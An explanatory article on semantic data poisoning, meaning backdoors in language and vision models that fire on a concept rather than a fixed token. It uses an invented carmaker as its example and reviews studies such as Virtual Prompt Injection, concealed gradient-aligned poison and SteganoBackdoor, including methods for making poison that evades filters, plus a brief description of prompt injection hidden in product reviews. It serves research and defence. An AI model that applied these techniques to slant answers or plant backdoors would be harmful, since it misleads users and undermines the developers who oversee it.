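# Semantic poisoning: training data that ties a concept to a chosen model output, compared with token-triggered backdoors

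## Poisoned training data, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The aim is often a backdoor, which is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input meets a certain condition. This condition is called the trigger, and the output or action the attacker wants it to produce is called the payload.

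Researchers have mostly studied token triggers, which are fixed characters or words, such as a rare string that nobody would type by accident. A concept trigger is something the input is about, such as a person, a company, a topic or a situation, however the user words it. Semantic poisoning is data poisoning that ties a payload to a concept trigger.

Suppose two attackers each want a chatbot to tell people that cars from Norvik Motors, an invented carmaker, are unsafe. The first trains the model to say this whenever a chosen nonsense string appears in the prompt. Ordinary customers will never type that string, so the attacker must type it or hide it in text that other people give the model. The second attacker trains the model to say this whenever anyone asks about Norvik. Customers then trigger the attack themselves when they ask, for example, whether the new estate car suits a family of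 five, so the attacker has nothing left to do once training ends.

### How a model learns from examples

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets those numbers from examples. In the simplest case, each example pairs an input with a correct answer, such as a photograph of a road sign with the label "stop sign". The training algorithm uses a formula called the loss to measure the gap between the network's answer and the label, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the total loss over all the examples. The network learns whatever patterns lower the loss, without anyone writing a rule for what a stop sign looks like, and the algorithm cannot distinguish genuine patterns from ones planted in the data.

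Large language models learn on the same principle, except that the labels come from the text itself. The model receives the beginning of a passage and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the actual next token is the label. In *Tense-based backdoor attacks on large language models*, a master's thesis from Delft, Schram (2024) describes the usual training stages, starting with pretraining on terabytes of text or more, mostly from the web. For Meta's original Llama model, Schram lists 67% of the data from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web pages, 15% from a cleaned-up version of the same archive, and 4.5% each from Wikipedia and the code-sharing site GitHub.

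Post-training comes next and uses far less data. Developers fine-tune the model on selected examples, such as questions with good answers. They may also have people rank several answers to the same prompt, then train the model towards the ones people prefer. These steps turn a predictor of web text into an assistant. An attacker can target either stage. They could publish a web page that disparages Norvik, which may be collected for pretraining, or add a question-and-answer pair to a public instruction dataset that developers may use in post-training.

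### From poisoned examples to a backdoor

The standard early demonstration is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). They copied some images of handwritten digits, brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a wrong label and retrained a digit recogniser on the enlarged set. The backdoored networks' error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the altered copies. When the bright pixel was present, the backdoored networks gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time.

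Gu and colleagues then put backdoors in detectors for American road signs, using a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. Their three backdoored detectors, one for each sticker design, classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three percentage points of the 90.0% achieved by a detector trained without poisoned data. But one of the three recognised only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the detector without a backdoor.

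A network can learn both behaviours because training minimises a single total to which clean and poisoned examples both contribute. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) puts the attacker's aim in this form, here with the model written out as F:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{\text{clean}} L(F_\theta(x), y) + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L(F_\theta(x'), y')$$

F is the model with parameters θ, and L is the loss. An ordinary input x has the correct label y, and an input x′ that contains the trigger has the payload y′ as its label. A network with enough capacity can do well on both groups because it can use the trigger to distinguish them. A test on clean inputs measures only the clean part of the total loss, so a backdoored model can pass it.

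Gu and colleagues define the trigger as a function that returns 1 if an input has the attacker's chosen property and 0 if it does not, so a trigger need not be a sticker or a string. In the Norvik case, a one-line program could check for the nonsense string. No such program can decide whether a prompt is about Norvik, because a user may refer to Norvik as "the company that made my sister's car". The model has to learn from examples which prompts are about Norvik, and what it learns may not match the attacker's definition.

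The attacker in *BadNets* also had much more control than someone who posts pages on the web. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who outsources training to a dishonest firm, and in some of the digit experiments they had to change the training settings to make the network fit the poisoned data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls an attack data poisoning if it touches only the data, and model poisoning if the attacker also interferes with the training procedure. An outsider who relies on web scraping can do only data poisoning, so success rates from papers in which the attacker ran the training are weak evidence about what an outsider could achieve.

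### Measuring a backdoor

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the payload. If a tester asks 200 questions about Norvik and the model calls the cars unsafe in 170 answers, the rate is 85%. Testers need a baseline to interpret this rate, because even an unpoisoned model might call the cars unsafe in 10 of the 200 answers (5%), perhaps because of a real recall.

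The attack success rate can be high even without poisoning. Schram trained a classifier to sort sentences by emotion and poisoned its training data so that it would label any sentence in a rare verb tense "joy". The attack success rate was 95.8% with 0.5% of the training examples poisoned, and 32.4% with none poisoned, apparently because the classifier performed poorly on the odd rewritten sentences. Schram excluded sentences whose correct label was "joy" from this measurement, since correct answers would otherwise have counted as successful attacks. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on attacking text classifiers, also excluded sentences that already had the target label.

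A false activation occurs when the model produces the payload for an input without the trigger. Suppose the tester asks 1,000 questions about other carmakers and the poisoned model calls the car unsafe in 8 answers where a clean model would not. The false activation rate is 0.8%. If only one car question in a thousand concerns Norvik, 100,000 car questions would produce about 85 payloads about Norvik and about 800 about other carmakers. People would notice a chatbot that warns them off cars in general. Attackers who use a token trigger can design it to avoid nearly all false activations. Gu and colleagues checked that the corner of every clean digit image was dark, so that no clean image could set off the backdoor.

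The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned. It depends on whether one counts documents or tokens, and both units are in use. If 100 of 10,000 documents are poisoned, the rate is 1% of documents. If the poisoned documents have 200 tokens each and the others average 1,000, the rate is about 0.2% of tokens. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a suite of French and English language models with harmless token triggers planted in their pretraining data, gives the number of poisoned samples (25,600 for each trigger) and the share of trigger tokens among all tokens.

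Even when papers count poisoned examples, they can calculate the poisoning rate differently. Qi and colleagues replaced ordinary examples with poisoned ones, whereas Gu and colleagues added poisoned copies to the full set, so 10 copies for every 100 originals make up 9.1% of the resulting dataset. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) poisons 10% of the examples outside the target class, which is 5% of the whole dataset if it has two equal classes. The rates also vary widely. Qi and colleagues poisoned 20% to 30% of the training examples, forty to sixty times the share that was enough for Schram's attack to work.

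### Two meanings of "syntactic"

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam et al., 2026) calls a trigger syntactic if it consists of specific tokens and semantic if it lies in the meaning of the input. The paper tests both kinds of backdoor side by side. By this definition, the nonsense string in the Norvik example is a syntactic trigger.

Qi and colleagues use "syntactic" differently, for a trigger that is a sentence structure. They used a paraphrasing program to rewrite training sentences into one rare pattern that opens with a subordinate clause, and gave the rewritten sentences the target label. "The Norvik is quiet at high speed" would become something like "When you drive it fast, the Norvik is quiet". The attack inserts no fixed word or phrase, and it still succeeded more than 90% of the time on sentiment, offensive-language and news classifiers. Qi and colleagues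 designed it because inserted words and sentences look out of place and simple filters catch them. Das and colleagues therefore use "syntactic" for attacks similar to those that the 2021 syntactic trigger was meant to improve on.

Both senses are still in use. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* uses the grammatical sense, in the same year as Das and colleagues. Schram treats verb tense as distinct from syntactic structure, although both are matters of grammar. Fendley and colleagues avoid the word for their categories. Their "concrete" triggers are fixed operations on the text, such as inserting a string, and their "meta-triggers" cover everything that needs a judgement about the text, including a change of syntax. Triggers of grammatical form are hard to class as either token triggers or concept triggers, because they have no fixed wording and are unrelated to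 what a sentence is about.

Qi and colleagues use "data poisoning" in a narrow sense, only for attacks that degrade a model's performance on normal inputs, and contrast these with backdoors. Fendley and colleagues count both as poisoning, and this wider sense is more useful for language models.

### Where the term "semantic backdoor" comes from

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) credits the idea of a semantic backdoor to *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), by Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues. They define it as a backdoor that makes a model give the attacker's chosen output on unmodified digital inputs. With the bright-pixel trigger in *BadNets*, the attacker had to edit each image at the moment of use. Bagdasaryan and colleagues instead used features already present in photographs of cars from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images: 30 green cars,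 21 with racing stripes and 12 in front of vertically striped walls. They trained a model to label such cars as birds while still labeling other cars correctly.

The evidence that the model had learned "green car" as a category is weak. The test for each feature used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three held-back photographs. The paper does not report false positives, on the ground that these are "not well-defined" when the model rightly labels many other images as birds. Counting the ordinary cars that the model mistook for birds would have tested more directly whether it had learned the category.

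This attack targeted federated learning, in which many devices each train a copy of a model on their own data and a server averages the results. The attacker controlled a participating device, rather than planting data to be scraped, and inflated the device's contribution so that it replaced the shared model. A single such contribution raised accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100%, after which it slowly declined. Poisoned data alone failed to plant the backdoor in one round. With repeated attempts, an attacker using only poisoned data had to control 20% of the participants to match what model replacement achieved with 1%.

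The green-car backdoor faded faster than the striped-wall one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspected that the honest participants had pictures resembling green cars, and that the correct labels on those pictures overwrote the backdoor. In ordinary data poisoning, honest reviews of Norvik's cars may likewise weaken an attack that targets Norvik by topic. An attack triggered by the nonsense string is less likely to be weakened this way, because nobody else writes about that string.

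The meaning of "semantic" has since changed. In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues also applied the term to a keyboard model that completes certain fixed sentence openings with the attacker's chosen word, because users type those openings unprompted. Das and colleagues (2026) would presumably call that trigger syntactic, since it consists of specific words. A trigger is semantic under the 2018 definition if nobody has to tamper with the input, and under the 2026 definition if its meaning rather than its wording sets off the payload. Questions about Norvik are semantic triggers under both definitions.

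Work on images has mostly kept closer to the original idea. *Hammer and Anvil* contrasts semantic triggers with artificial ones and again uses green cars as the example. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) is an exception, because it uses an image-editing model to add black sunglasses to people's faces. The trigger still counts as semantic there because it looks like a natural part of the scene.

*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses the term "semantic poisoning" most broadly, to cover false content planted without any specific trigger, such as a bogus medical claim spread through Wikipedia articles. A planted story about faulty Norvik brakes would fit that description. An outside observer could find it hard to distinguish from a concept-triggered backdoor, since in both cases the model tells a customer who asks about Norvik that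 the cars are unsafe. The backdoor is more general because its payload can be something other than a claim about the company, such as a hostile tone or a refusal to answer.

### Attacks that leave the training data alone

A chatbot can call Norvik's cars unsafe without any poison in its training data. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes while in use. Schram's example is an image that a model should classify but that contains written commands, which the model follows instead. A rival of Norvik could hide such an instruction in a product review and wait for customers to paste the review into a chatbot. The model's parameters stay as they were, and a new conversation without the review goes normally. (Virtual Prompt Injection, in spite of its name, is a data-poisoning attack on post-training.)

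Many chatbots search the web while they answer. A false page about Norvik that ranks well in the results can shape an answer the day it goes up, even if no training set ever included it, but it stops influencing new answers once it disappears from the results. A poisoned model gives the payload even with search switched off, and keeps giving it after the poisoned pages are gone from the web, until its developers retrain or repair it. The same page can be a search result first and, if a crawler collects it, training data later. A screenshot of a chatbot repeating a false claim about Norvik is therefore poor evidence of poisoning unless the tester has ruled out live search.

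## What activates a concept trigger

Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda via AI?*, define a semantic backdoor with the help of a trigger function T, which returns 1 or 0 as in *BadNets*. A language model M has such a backdoor if, for some T and some set Y of target outputs,

$$P(M(x) \in Y \mid T(x)=1) \gg P(M(x) \in Y \mid T(x)=0)$$

Here x is a prompt and M(x) is the model's answer. The left side is the probability of a target output when the prompt contains the trigger, and the right side is the probability when it does not. The symbol ≫ means "much greater than", and the definition sets no threshold. In the Norvik case, T(x) is 1 when the prompt is about Norvik, and Y is the set of all answers that call Norvik's cars unsafe.

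### Biases and true beliefs also fit the definition

Unpoisoned models also satisfy this inequality for many choices of T and Y. For example, if T returns 1 for questions about the capital of France and Y contains the answers that name Paris, the inequality holds for any competent model. If Norvik had recalled its cars over faulty brakes, a model that learned of the recall from honest news reports would satisfy it too.

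A model with an ordinary bias would also appear to have a semantic backdoor. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) questioned a clean copy of Alpaca, an early chatbot built on Llama, about ten well-known people. The model gave negative answers to 35.5% of the questions about Donald Trump and to at most 2% of those about anyone else. Clean Alpaca therefore appears to have a semantic backdoor, with "about Trump" as the trigger and negative answers as the target. Min and colleagues accept this consequence, writing that semantic backdoors can arise from biased datasets as well as from attacks, and that the two are difficult to distinguish. They therefore use "semantic backdoor" for a pattern of behaviour, whatever its cause, whereas data poisoning requires an attacker.

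The definition requires only that some function T exists, so a tester could collect the prompts that happened to produce a hostile answer and call them the trigger. To prevent this, testers have to choose T before they see the answers. The definition also doesn't distinguish concept triggers from token triggers, because the inequality holds for a token trigger if T checks for a nonsense string.

A better measure of poisoning compares the poisoned model with one trained in the same way on clean data. If the subscripts p and c stand for the poisoned and the clean model, the effect of the poison is

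$$[P_p(Y \mid T{=}1) - P_c(Y \mid T{=}1)] - [P_p(Y \mid T{=}0) - P_c(Y \mid T{=}0)]$$

With the earlier Norvik figures (85% for the poisoned model, 5% for the clean one and 0.8% false activations), the effect specific to Norvik is 85 − 5 − 0.8 = 79.2 percentage points. Developers can sometimes train the clean model for this comparison, but outsiders usually cannot.

Min and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 100 question-and-answer pairs that disparaged a public figure and 100 pairs on other subjects. The poisoned version of Mistral 7B then answered 88% of new questions about the figure negatively and 71% of questions on other subjects positively. These results match the inequality, but without the clean model's answers, they don't show how negative Mistral was about the figure before poisoning. It could already have been negative, since RAVEN, the detector from the same paper, flagged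 an unmodified Llama 3.1 for its negative framing of the same person.

### From fixed strings to inferred conditions

Triggers differ in how far they generalise beyond the exact inputs in the poisoned examples. The table lists them from narrow to broad and gives a test to distinguish each kind from the one above it.

| What sets off the payload | Norvik example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed string | A nonsense string in the prompt | Remove or change one character |
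| A name | "Norvik", including misspellings and "Norvik's" | Misspell the company's name, then ask about a street called Norvik |
| A topic under any wording | "The company that made my sister's car" | Ask about Norvik without naming it |
| A feature the model represents internally | The internal activity that accompanies questions about Norvik | Suppress this activity during a Norvik question, then induce it during an unrelated one |
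| A condition the model must infer | News about Norvik from after the training data ends | Compare prompts that match in topic and style but differ in whether the condition holds |

These tests need controls. A tester who asks about "the company that made my sister's car" must give the model enough information to identify the company, and should first check that it can. If the model cannot identify the company as Norvik, a normal answer is not evidence against a topic trigger. A question about the street called Norvik checks for the opposite error, which is mistaking a name trigger for a topic trigger. If the model warns people about the street's safety, it has learned to react to the name rather than the carmaker.

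Testing for an internal feature requires access to the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing an input. The feature may not match the topic as people understand it. For example, a model might represent Norvik mainly as a Scandinavian carmaker and then produce the payload for other Scandinavian carmakers too. The last two rows of the table overlap, because a model that infers a condition has to represent the result somewhere. Unlike a topic, an inferred condition doesn't have to be mentioned in the prompt.

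### Virtual Prompt Injection from start to finish

Virtual Prompt Injection, which Yan and colleagues introduced, is one of the clearest examples of semantic poisoning in a chatbot. The attacker adds examples to the post-training data but has no control over the training itself. They might publish a poisoned dataset that a developer adopts, or work for a company that writes training examples.

The attacker first chooses a topic and a hidden instruction, which Yan and colleagues call the virtual prompt. In one experiment, the topic was Joe Biden and the instruction was to make the answer subtly more negative about him where appropriate. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT write varied, ordinary requests about Biden, such as one to analyse his health care plan. They then added the hidden instruction to each request and gave the combined text to a stronger "teacher" model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003,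 which wrote a slanted answer.

Next, Yan and colleagues removed the hidden instruction to disparage Biden and paired each slanted answer with the original request. The resulting examples look like normal questions with somewhat unfavourable answers. The researchers replaced 520 of Alpaca's roughly 52,000 training examples (1%) with these pairs and trained the 7-billion-parameter version with Alpaca's standard script. The model learned to answer questions about Biden as if they still included the instruction.

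For each topic, Yan and colleagues tested the model on 200 new requests, after excluding any worded too similarly to the training requests. ChatGPT rated the answers as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers repeated the attack with OpenAI and abortion as topics, and also asked each poisoned model about nine related topics. The table shows the share of negative answers for each target and for the related topic most similar to it.

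| Target topic | Clean model | Poisoned model | Related topic | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 44.5% | Kamala Harris | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 72.0% | DeepMind | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 32.0% | Euthanasia | 7.3% | 10.2% |

With Harris as the comparison, the effect specific to Biden is 43 percentage points. The attack on OpenAI spread somewhat more, nearly doubling negative answers about DeepMind. In a control experiment, Yan and colleagues added the same requests with unslanted answers, and only 0.5% of the model's answers about Biden were negative, so the extra training on Biden questions did not itself make the model negative.

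The attack success rate of 44.5% is about as high as the teacher model could reach. When text-davinci-003 was given the hidden instruction openly, it answered 44.0% of the Biden requests negatively. Some requests, such as a question about which president Biden served under, leave little room for a negative answer. Clean Alpaca answered only 11.0% negatively when given the instruction openly, so the poisoned examples influenced Alpaca more than the explicit instruction did.

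The comparison with the clean model also matters when the attack uses a positive slant. The model poisoned to favor Biden gave positive answers to 93.0% of requests about him, but the clean model already did so for 82.5%.

Even with only 52 poisoned examples, or 0.1% of the training set, about 40% of the answers about Biden were negative. Ordinary examples on the same topic weaken the attack. When 0.5% of the training examples were poisoned, adding ordinary examples about Biden equal to 1% of the dataset reduced negative answers from 44.5% to 13.0%. The original Alpaca data had only seven requests that mentioned Biden. Correctly labelled pictures of green cars may have weakened the backdoor in the federated-learning experiment in the same way.

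The low rate for Harris shows that the model had not simply learned to disparage Democratic politicians. These results do not show whether the trigger was Biden the person or the word "Biden", because Yan and colleagues report no separate results for requests that refer to him without naming him. Another of their experiments comes closer to testing whether a topic acts as a trigger under different wording. The poisoned examples paired requests to write Python programs with answers that contained a harmless extra line of code, and the test gave the model unfinished Python programs to complete. The extra line appeared in 39.6% of the completed programs, compared with 3.0% of answers to questions about Java.

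Yan and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, their method is a "targeted poisoning attack", because the trigger is the main subject of the request rather than something added to it. They still call it a backdoor, as most later work does.

### Visual concepts as triggers

A concept trigger in an image has no name for the model to match. Researchers have tested such triggers by scoring every training image for a concept and poisoning the ones with the highest scores.

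*C2 Attack* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) used this approach against classifiers built on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Its method, the Concept Confusion Attack, gives the top-scoring 1% of training images the attacker's label and leaves the pictures unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the collection with the green cars, the attack success rate was 100% for each of ten concepts, including "oven", "engine" and "airplane". Accuracy on other images stayed between 96.4% and 97.8%, compared with 98.1% for a clean classifier. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection, the attack succeeded in 90.0% to 93.6% of cases.

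The 100% figures are less impressive than they look. The attacker's label on CIFAR-10 was "airplane", and a clean classifier would presumably already give that label to most of the images that score highest for "airplane". CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs of animals and vehicles, so few can show an oven. The images with the highest "oven" scores must share something that the scoring program detects, and the classifier learned to recognise it. These results don't establish whether the classifier would react to a picture of an actual oven.

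*Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (Shen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on models that write text about images. One method, Concept-Thresholding Poisoning, uses a small classifier to score each training image for a concept such as "dog". If the score exceeds a threshold, the attacker inserts a fixed phrase into the caption. Shen and colleagues set the threshold to poison 1% of the examples. With dogs as the trigger, the model BLIP-2 produced the phrase for 83.0% of high-scoring images from the photo collection Flickr8k and 96.2% of those from a larger collection, COCO. Another model, LLaVA, reached 95.8% to 100% on three collections.

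More abstract concepts gave mixed results. On Flickr8k, BLIP-2's attack success rate was 100% for "yellow", 69.0% for "thin" and 35.7% for "curved". Each rate may be based on only a few dozen images, because few of the 1,000 test images score above the threshold.

The threshold also makes the trigger narrower than the word "dog" suggests. Dogs are common in Flickr8k, so if only 1% of the examples are poisoned, most dog pictures keep their normal captions. The model therefore has to learn how strongly an image shows a dog, and a function that returns only 1 or 0 describes the attacker's labels better than it describes the model's behaviour. *Backdooring VLMs via Concept-Driven Triggers*, a workshop paper on a similar attack, found that attack success correlated with the strength of the concept in the image, so a picture just below the attacker's threshold may sometimes set off the payload.

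Neither attack is evidence of what an outsider could do through scraped images. Hu and colleagues assume an attacker with full control of training, and Shen and colleagues made use of such control. They multiplied the loss on poisoned examples by a weight γ:

$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + \gamma \, L_{\text{poison}}$$

For LLaVA on Flickr8k, the attack success rate rose from 0% at γ = 1 to 33% at γ = 10, 67% at γ = 100 and 100% at γ = 1,000. Someone who only supplies images and captions cannot set γ.

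Shen and colleagues also tried to attack an internal feature. They attached a temporary layer that made the model's concepts explicit, and trained the model to suppress the ones it associated most strongly with the word "cat". During this stage they removed every caption that mentioned cats. After removing the layer, they tested the model on images that a clean model captioned with the word "cat". The attacked model left out the word for 98.9% of these images when trained on COCO, but for only 34.1% when trained on the much smaller Flickr8k. The attack is model poisoning, not data poisoning, because the attacker has to manipulate activations during training.

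### News from after the training data ends

A trigger can also depend on how the prompt relates to the model's training data. Price and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce a payload when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. The model has to recognise that it did not learn about the event in training, because no particular word or subject marks such a headline.

Language models can distinguish past from future events to a considerable extent. Price and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to make this distinction, and the probes were right 90% of the time. This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the backdoor uses it. A useful further test would be to show the model invented headlines about events before its training cut-off. If these also trigger the payload, the model is reacting to unfamiliar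 claims rather than to their date.

Further training on helpful, harmless and honest answers worked well at removing the future-event backdoors but poorly at removing those with simpler triggers, although the difference was smaller in the larger model tested. An attacker who chooses a subtler trigger may therefore get a less durable backdoor.

### Who sets off the payload

An attacker who uses a token trigger has to deliver it, but this lets them choose who sees the payload. For example, they could target one buyer of company vans by hiding the nonsense string in a document that the buyer will give to a chatbot. Everyone else gets normal answers, and the backdoor may stay secret as long as nobody else discovers the string.

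Users supply a concept trigger themselves, so the attack can affect far more people than one triggered by a token. Yan and colleagues point out that their attack reaches well-meaning users, who far outnumber people trying to misuse a model. But an attacker who wants to mislead a single van buyer must mislead everyone who asks about Norvik. Restricting the trigger to questions about buying Norvik vans in bulk would affect fewer people, but it would still depend on what users ask rather than who they are.

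The people who see the payload can also report it. Norvik's own staff are likely to ask chatbots about Norvik, and they know best when an answer is false. A crude payload, such as the same false sentence in every answer, would probably not last long. A slant is harder to notice. Yan and colleagues read their model's answers and found the bias difficult to identify without consulting other sources. More than half of the answers about Biden were not negative, so a user who asked one or two questions might see nothing odd.

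The slant was measurable when Yan and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade the answers on a scale of 1 to 10. The poisoned model's answers about Biden averaged 5.3, compared with 7.3 for the clean model. On general requests the two models scored 5.0 and 5.1, so a developer who tested only general quality would probably have missed the attack.

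## Poisoned examples that never mention the trigger

A simple count could reveal the Virtual Prompt Injection attack on Joe Biden. Every poisoned example was a request about him, and 520 such requests would stand out in a dataset that originally had seven. Most poisoning attacks share this weakness, because each poisoned example contains both the trigger and the payload. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), for instance, the poisoned examples are texts that contain the name "James Bond" and have a positive label. After training, the model treats the name as positive even in other tasks, and it labels toxic texts as harmless if they mention James Bond.

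Once customers complain about a chatbot's answers on Norvik, its developer can search the training data for "Norvik". The search returns every poisoned example that names the company, along with the clean ones, and a reviewer can compare them. It misses poisoned examples that don't contain the name.

### Choosing text by its effect on the parameters

A neural network uses the same parameters for all its inputs, so training it on a sentence about gardening also affects its answers about Norvik. These side effects are normally tiny and haphazard, but an attacker can look for sentences whose effects push the model towards the payload.

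Suppose t is a target example that contains both trigger and payload, and p is a poisoned example that contains no trigger. Training adjusts the parameters with the help of the gradient, a list that gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. If g_t and g_p are the gradients for the two examples, one small training step of size η on p changes the loss on t by about

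$$\Delta L_t \approx -\eta \,(g_t \cdot g_p)$$

The product in brackets is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Training on p then lowers the loss on t, so the model moves towards the payload as it would if trained on t. The words of p affect the update only through its gradient, so p doesn't have to mention Norvik.

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, used this principle against a classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They wanted it to label any sentence containing the title "James Bond: No Time to Die" as positive. Training a model to completion on each candidate set of poisoned examples would have taken far too long, so they estimated each set's effect on how the model handles the title from a single training step. They averaged the estimate over several clean models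 of their own, because a real attacker would not know the victim's parameters. The finished examples shared no word or word fragment with the title.

They added 50 of these examples to a training set of 67,439, a poisoning rate of about 0.07%. The classifier then labelled 49% of negative sentences about the film as positive, compared with 100% when the 50 examples named the film. Leaving out the film's name therefore roughly halved the attack's success rate. It did not make the attack more visible in general tests, since accuracy on ordinary sentences fell by at most 0.1 percentage points in either case.

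Similarity between the model's internal representations of the poisoned examples and of the film title does not fully explain why the poison works. Wallace and colleagues compared the classifier's representations of the sentences. Before poisoning, many of the poisoned examples were farther from the sentences about the film than ordinary training examples were.

The method was weaker when the model had to write text. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments and tried to make it write negative sentences after the words "Apple iPhone". With 150 poisoned examples that omitted that phrase, nearly 20% of the continuations were negative. The published samples still contain complaints about phones and mention other technology brands, so a reviewer who searched for the topic rather than the name might have found them.

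In a third test, Wallace and colleagues tried to make a German-to-English translator render "iced coffee" as "hot coffee". They relaxed their rule for this test and allowed the word "coffee" in the poisoned examples. The attack succeeded more than 40% of the time with up to 150 poisoned examples, some of them repeated.

### Poison that reads like ordinary text

Much of this early poison was ungrammatical, which made it easier to filter out, and each example contributed only a little to the backdoor. Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025), in *SteganoBackdoor*, tried to fix both problems. Their program rewrites a sentence gradually and gives each version three scores. The first measures how much a single training step on the sentence raises the model's confidence in the payload when an input contains the trigger. The second penalises sentences that a language model rates as unnatural, and the third penalises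 words that the model represents similarly to the trigger. As the trigger words disappear, their influence spreads across the rest of the sentence, until no single word accounts for much of it.

Xue and colleagues report on 26 settings, which used models of 120 million to 14 billion parameters and poisoned less than 1% of the training examples. In 20 of these settings, they compared three kinds of poison, each with its own trigger and 50 poisoned examples. They measured the attack success rate, passed the poisoned examples through five filters, retrained the model with the poisoned examples that remained, and measured the rate again. The table shows three of the results before and after filtering.

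| Model | Trigger | Poison that names the trigger | Earlier trigger-free method | SteganoBackdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | James Bond | 97.3%, then 14.6% | 73.2%, then 15.6% | 93.5%, then 88.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | John Wick | 96.2%, then 17.6% | 67.5%, then 43.2% | 87.1%, then 56.7% |
| Phi-4 14B | Peter Griffin | over 99%, then 23.8% | 63.3%, then 45.9% | 94.9%, then 91.4% |

After filtering, SteganoBackdoor's lowest result was the one for Llama 3.2 3B, and its highest was over 99%. For the James Bond trigger, 37 of the 50 SteganoBackdoor examples survived the filters, compared with 3 of the 50 that named him. The earlier method reached 73.2% here, higher than the 49% that Wallace and colleagues reported for the same kind of classifier. Their trigger was the full film title, so trigger length may explain part of the difference.

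The test favoured the defender because Xue and colleagues removed only poison and kept all the clean examples. A real filter also discards some clean text, which limits how strict it can be. The test also favoured the attacker, because most of the filters look for examples that already set off the backdoor or contain something resembling a trigger, and the researchers designed their poison to have neither property.

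What an attacker needs to know is less clear. Xue and colleagues describe an attacker who supplies training data and knows only the victim's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. But their method fine-tunes a copy of the victim model and uses it to score every sentence. Their transfer tests suggest that the copy matters. Poison made for RoBERTa-base succeeded 93.5% of the time on that model but only 5.6% of the time on RoBERTa-large, although the two normally share a tokenizer. It succeeded 94.2% of the time on a version of RoBERTa-base that other researchers had fine-tuned separately. Poison made for either of two sizes of Qwen1.5 succeeded more than 97% of the time on the other. A shared tokenizer therefore appears to be necessary but not sufficient, and an attacker without a copy of the victim or a suitable relative of it could easily fail.

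All of these tests involved classification, even those on models that normally write text. Xue and colleagues gave such models a fixed prompt and recorded which label they chose, arguing that open-ended answers vary too much with wording and random sampling to measure cleanly. This is reasonable for comparing attacks, but it doesn't show whether the method could slant a chatbot's answers. The iPhone experiment suggests that slanting them would be harder. In the Norvik case, the evidence applies most directly to a firm that uses a language model to sort customer reviews, where the attack could make the model label praise for Norvik as complaints.

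The triggers were also narrower than the word "semantic" suggests, because Xue and colleagues inserted the trigger phrase itself into the test sentences. They did not test whether a description such as "the spy with the licence to kill" would have the same effect as the name "James Bond".

### Secret responses learned in pretraining

In all of these tests except the one on translation, the researchers fine-tuned an existing model. Pretraining a language model is harder to poison, because the model starts from random parameters and trains on billions of tokens of other text. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) tried trigger-free poison at this stage so that a dataset's owner could prove that somebody had trained a model on it.

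The dataset owner chooses a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens. The owner then adds text to the dataset whose gradient is aligned as closely as possible with the gradient for the secret pair. A model trained on the dataset should assign a high probability to the secret response after the secret prompt, even though neither appears in the dataset.

Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens, less than 0.005% of them poisoned. They counted a hit when a token of the secret response was among the model's most likely next tokens (up to the top 20). The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, so a random token has about a 0.04% chance of being in an unrelated model's top 20. With four secrets of one token each, the chance of four hits is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The 360-million-parameter model achieved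 a result about this unlikely when 0.003% of its training tokens were poisoned. For the largest model, with four secret responses of five tokens each, the probability of a result this good by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵.

These probabilities mean that the poison almost certainly had an effect, but they don't measure how often the attack succeeds. A model can pass the test by ranking the right token twentieth, even if it then writes something else. In the example that Bouaziz and colleagues show, the model produced the secret response only after the secret prompt. They also found that the attack worked better when the secret prompt and response appeared openly in the data, just as Wallace and colleagues found that theirs worked better when the poison named the film.

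The attacker doesn't need an exact copy of the victim here. Poison made with a model of one size worked on the other two, and poison from the largest model worked best on the smallest. However, all the models shared a tokenizer, a basic design and a source of training text, and the attacker first had to pretrain a model in a similar way. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether the poison transfers to another tokenizer or whether the secret survives post-training.

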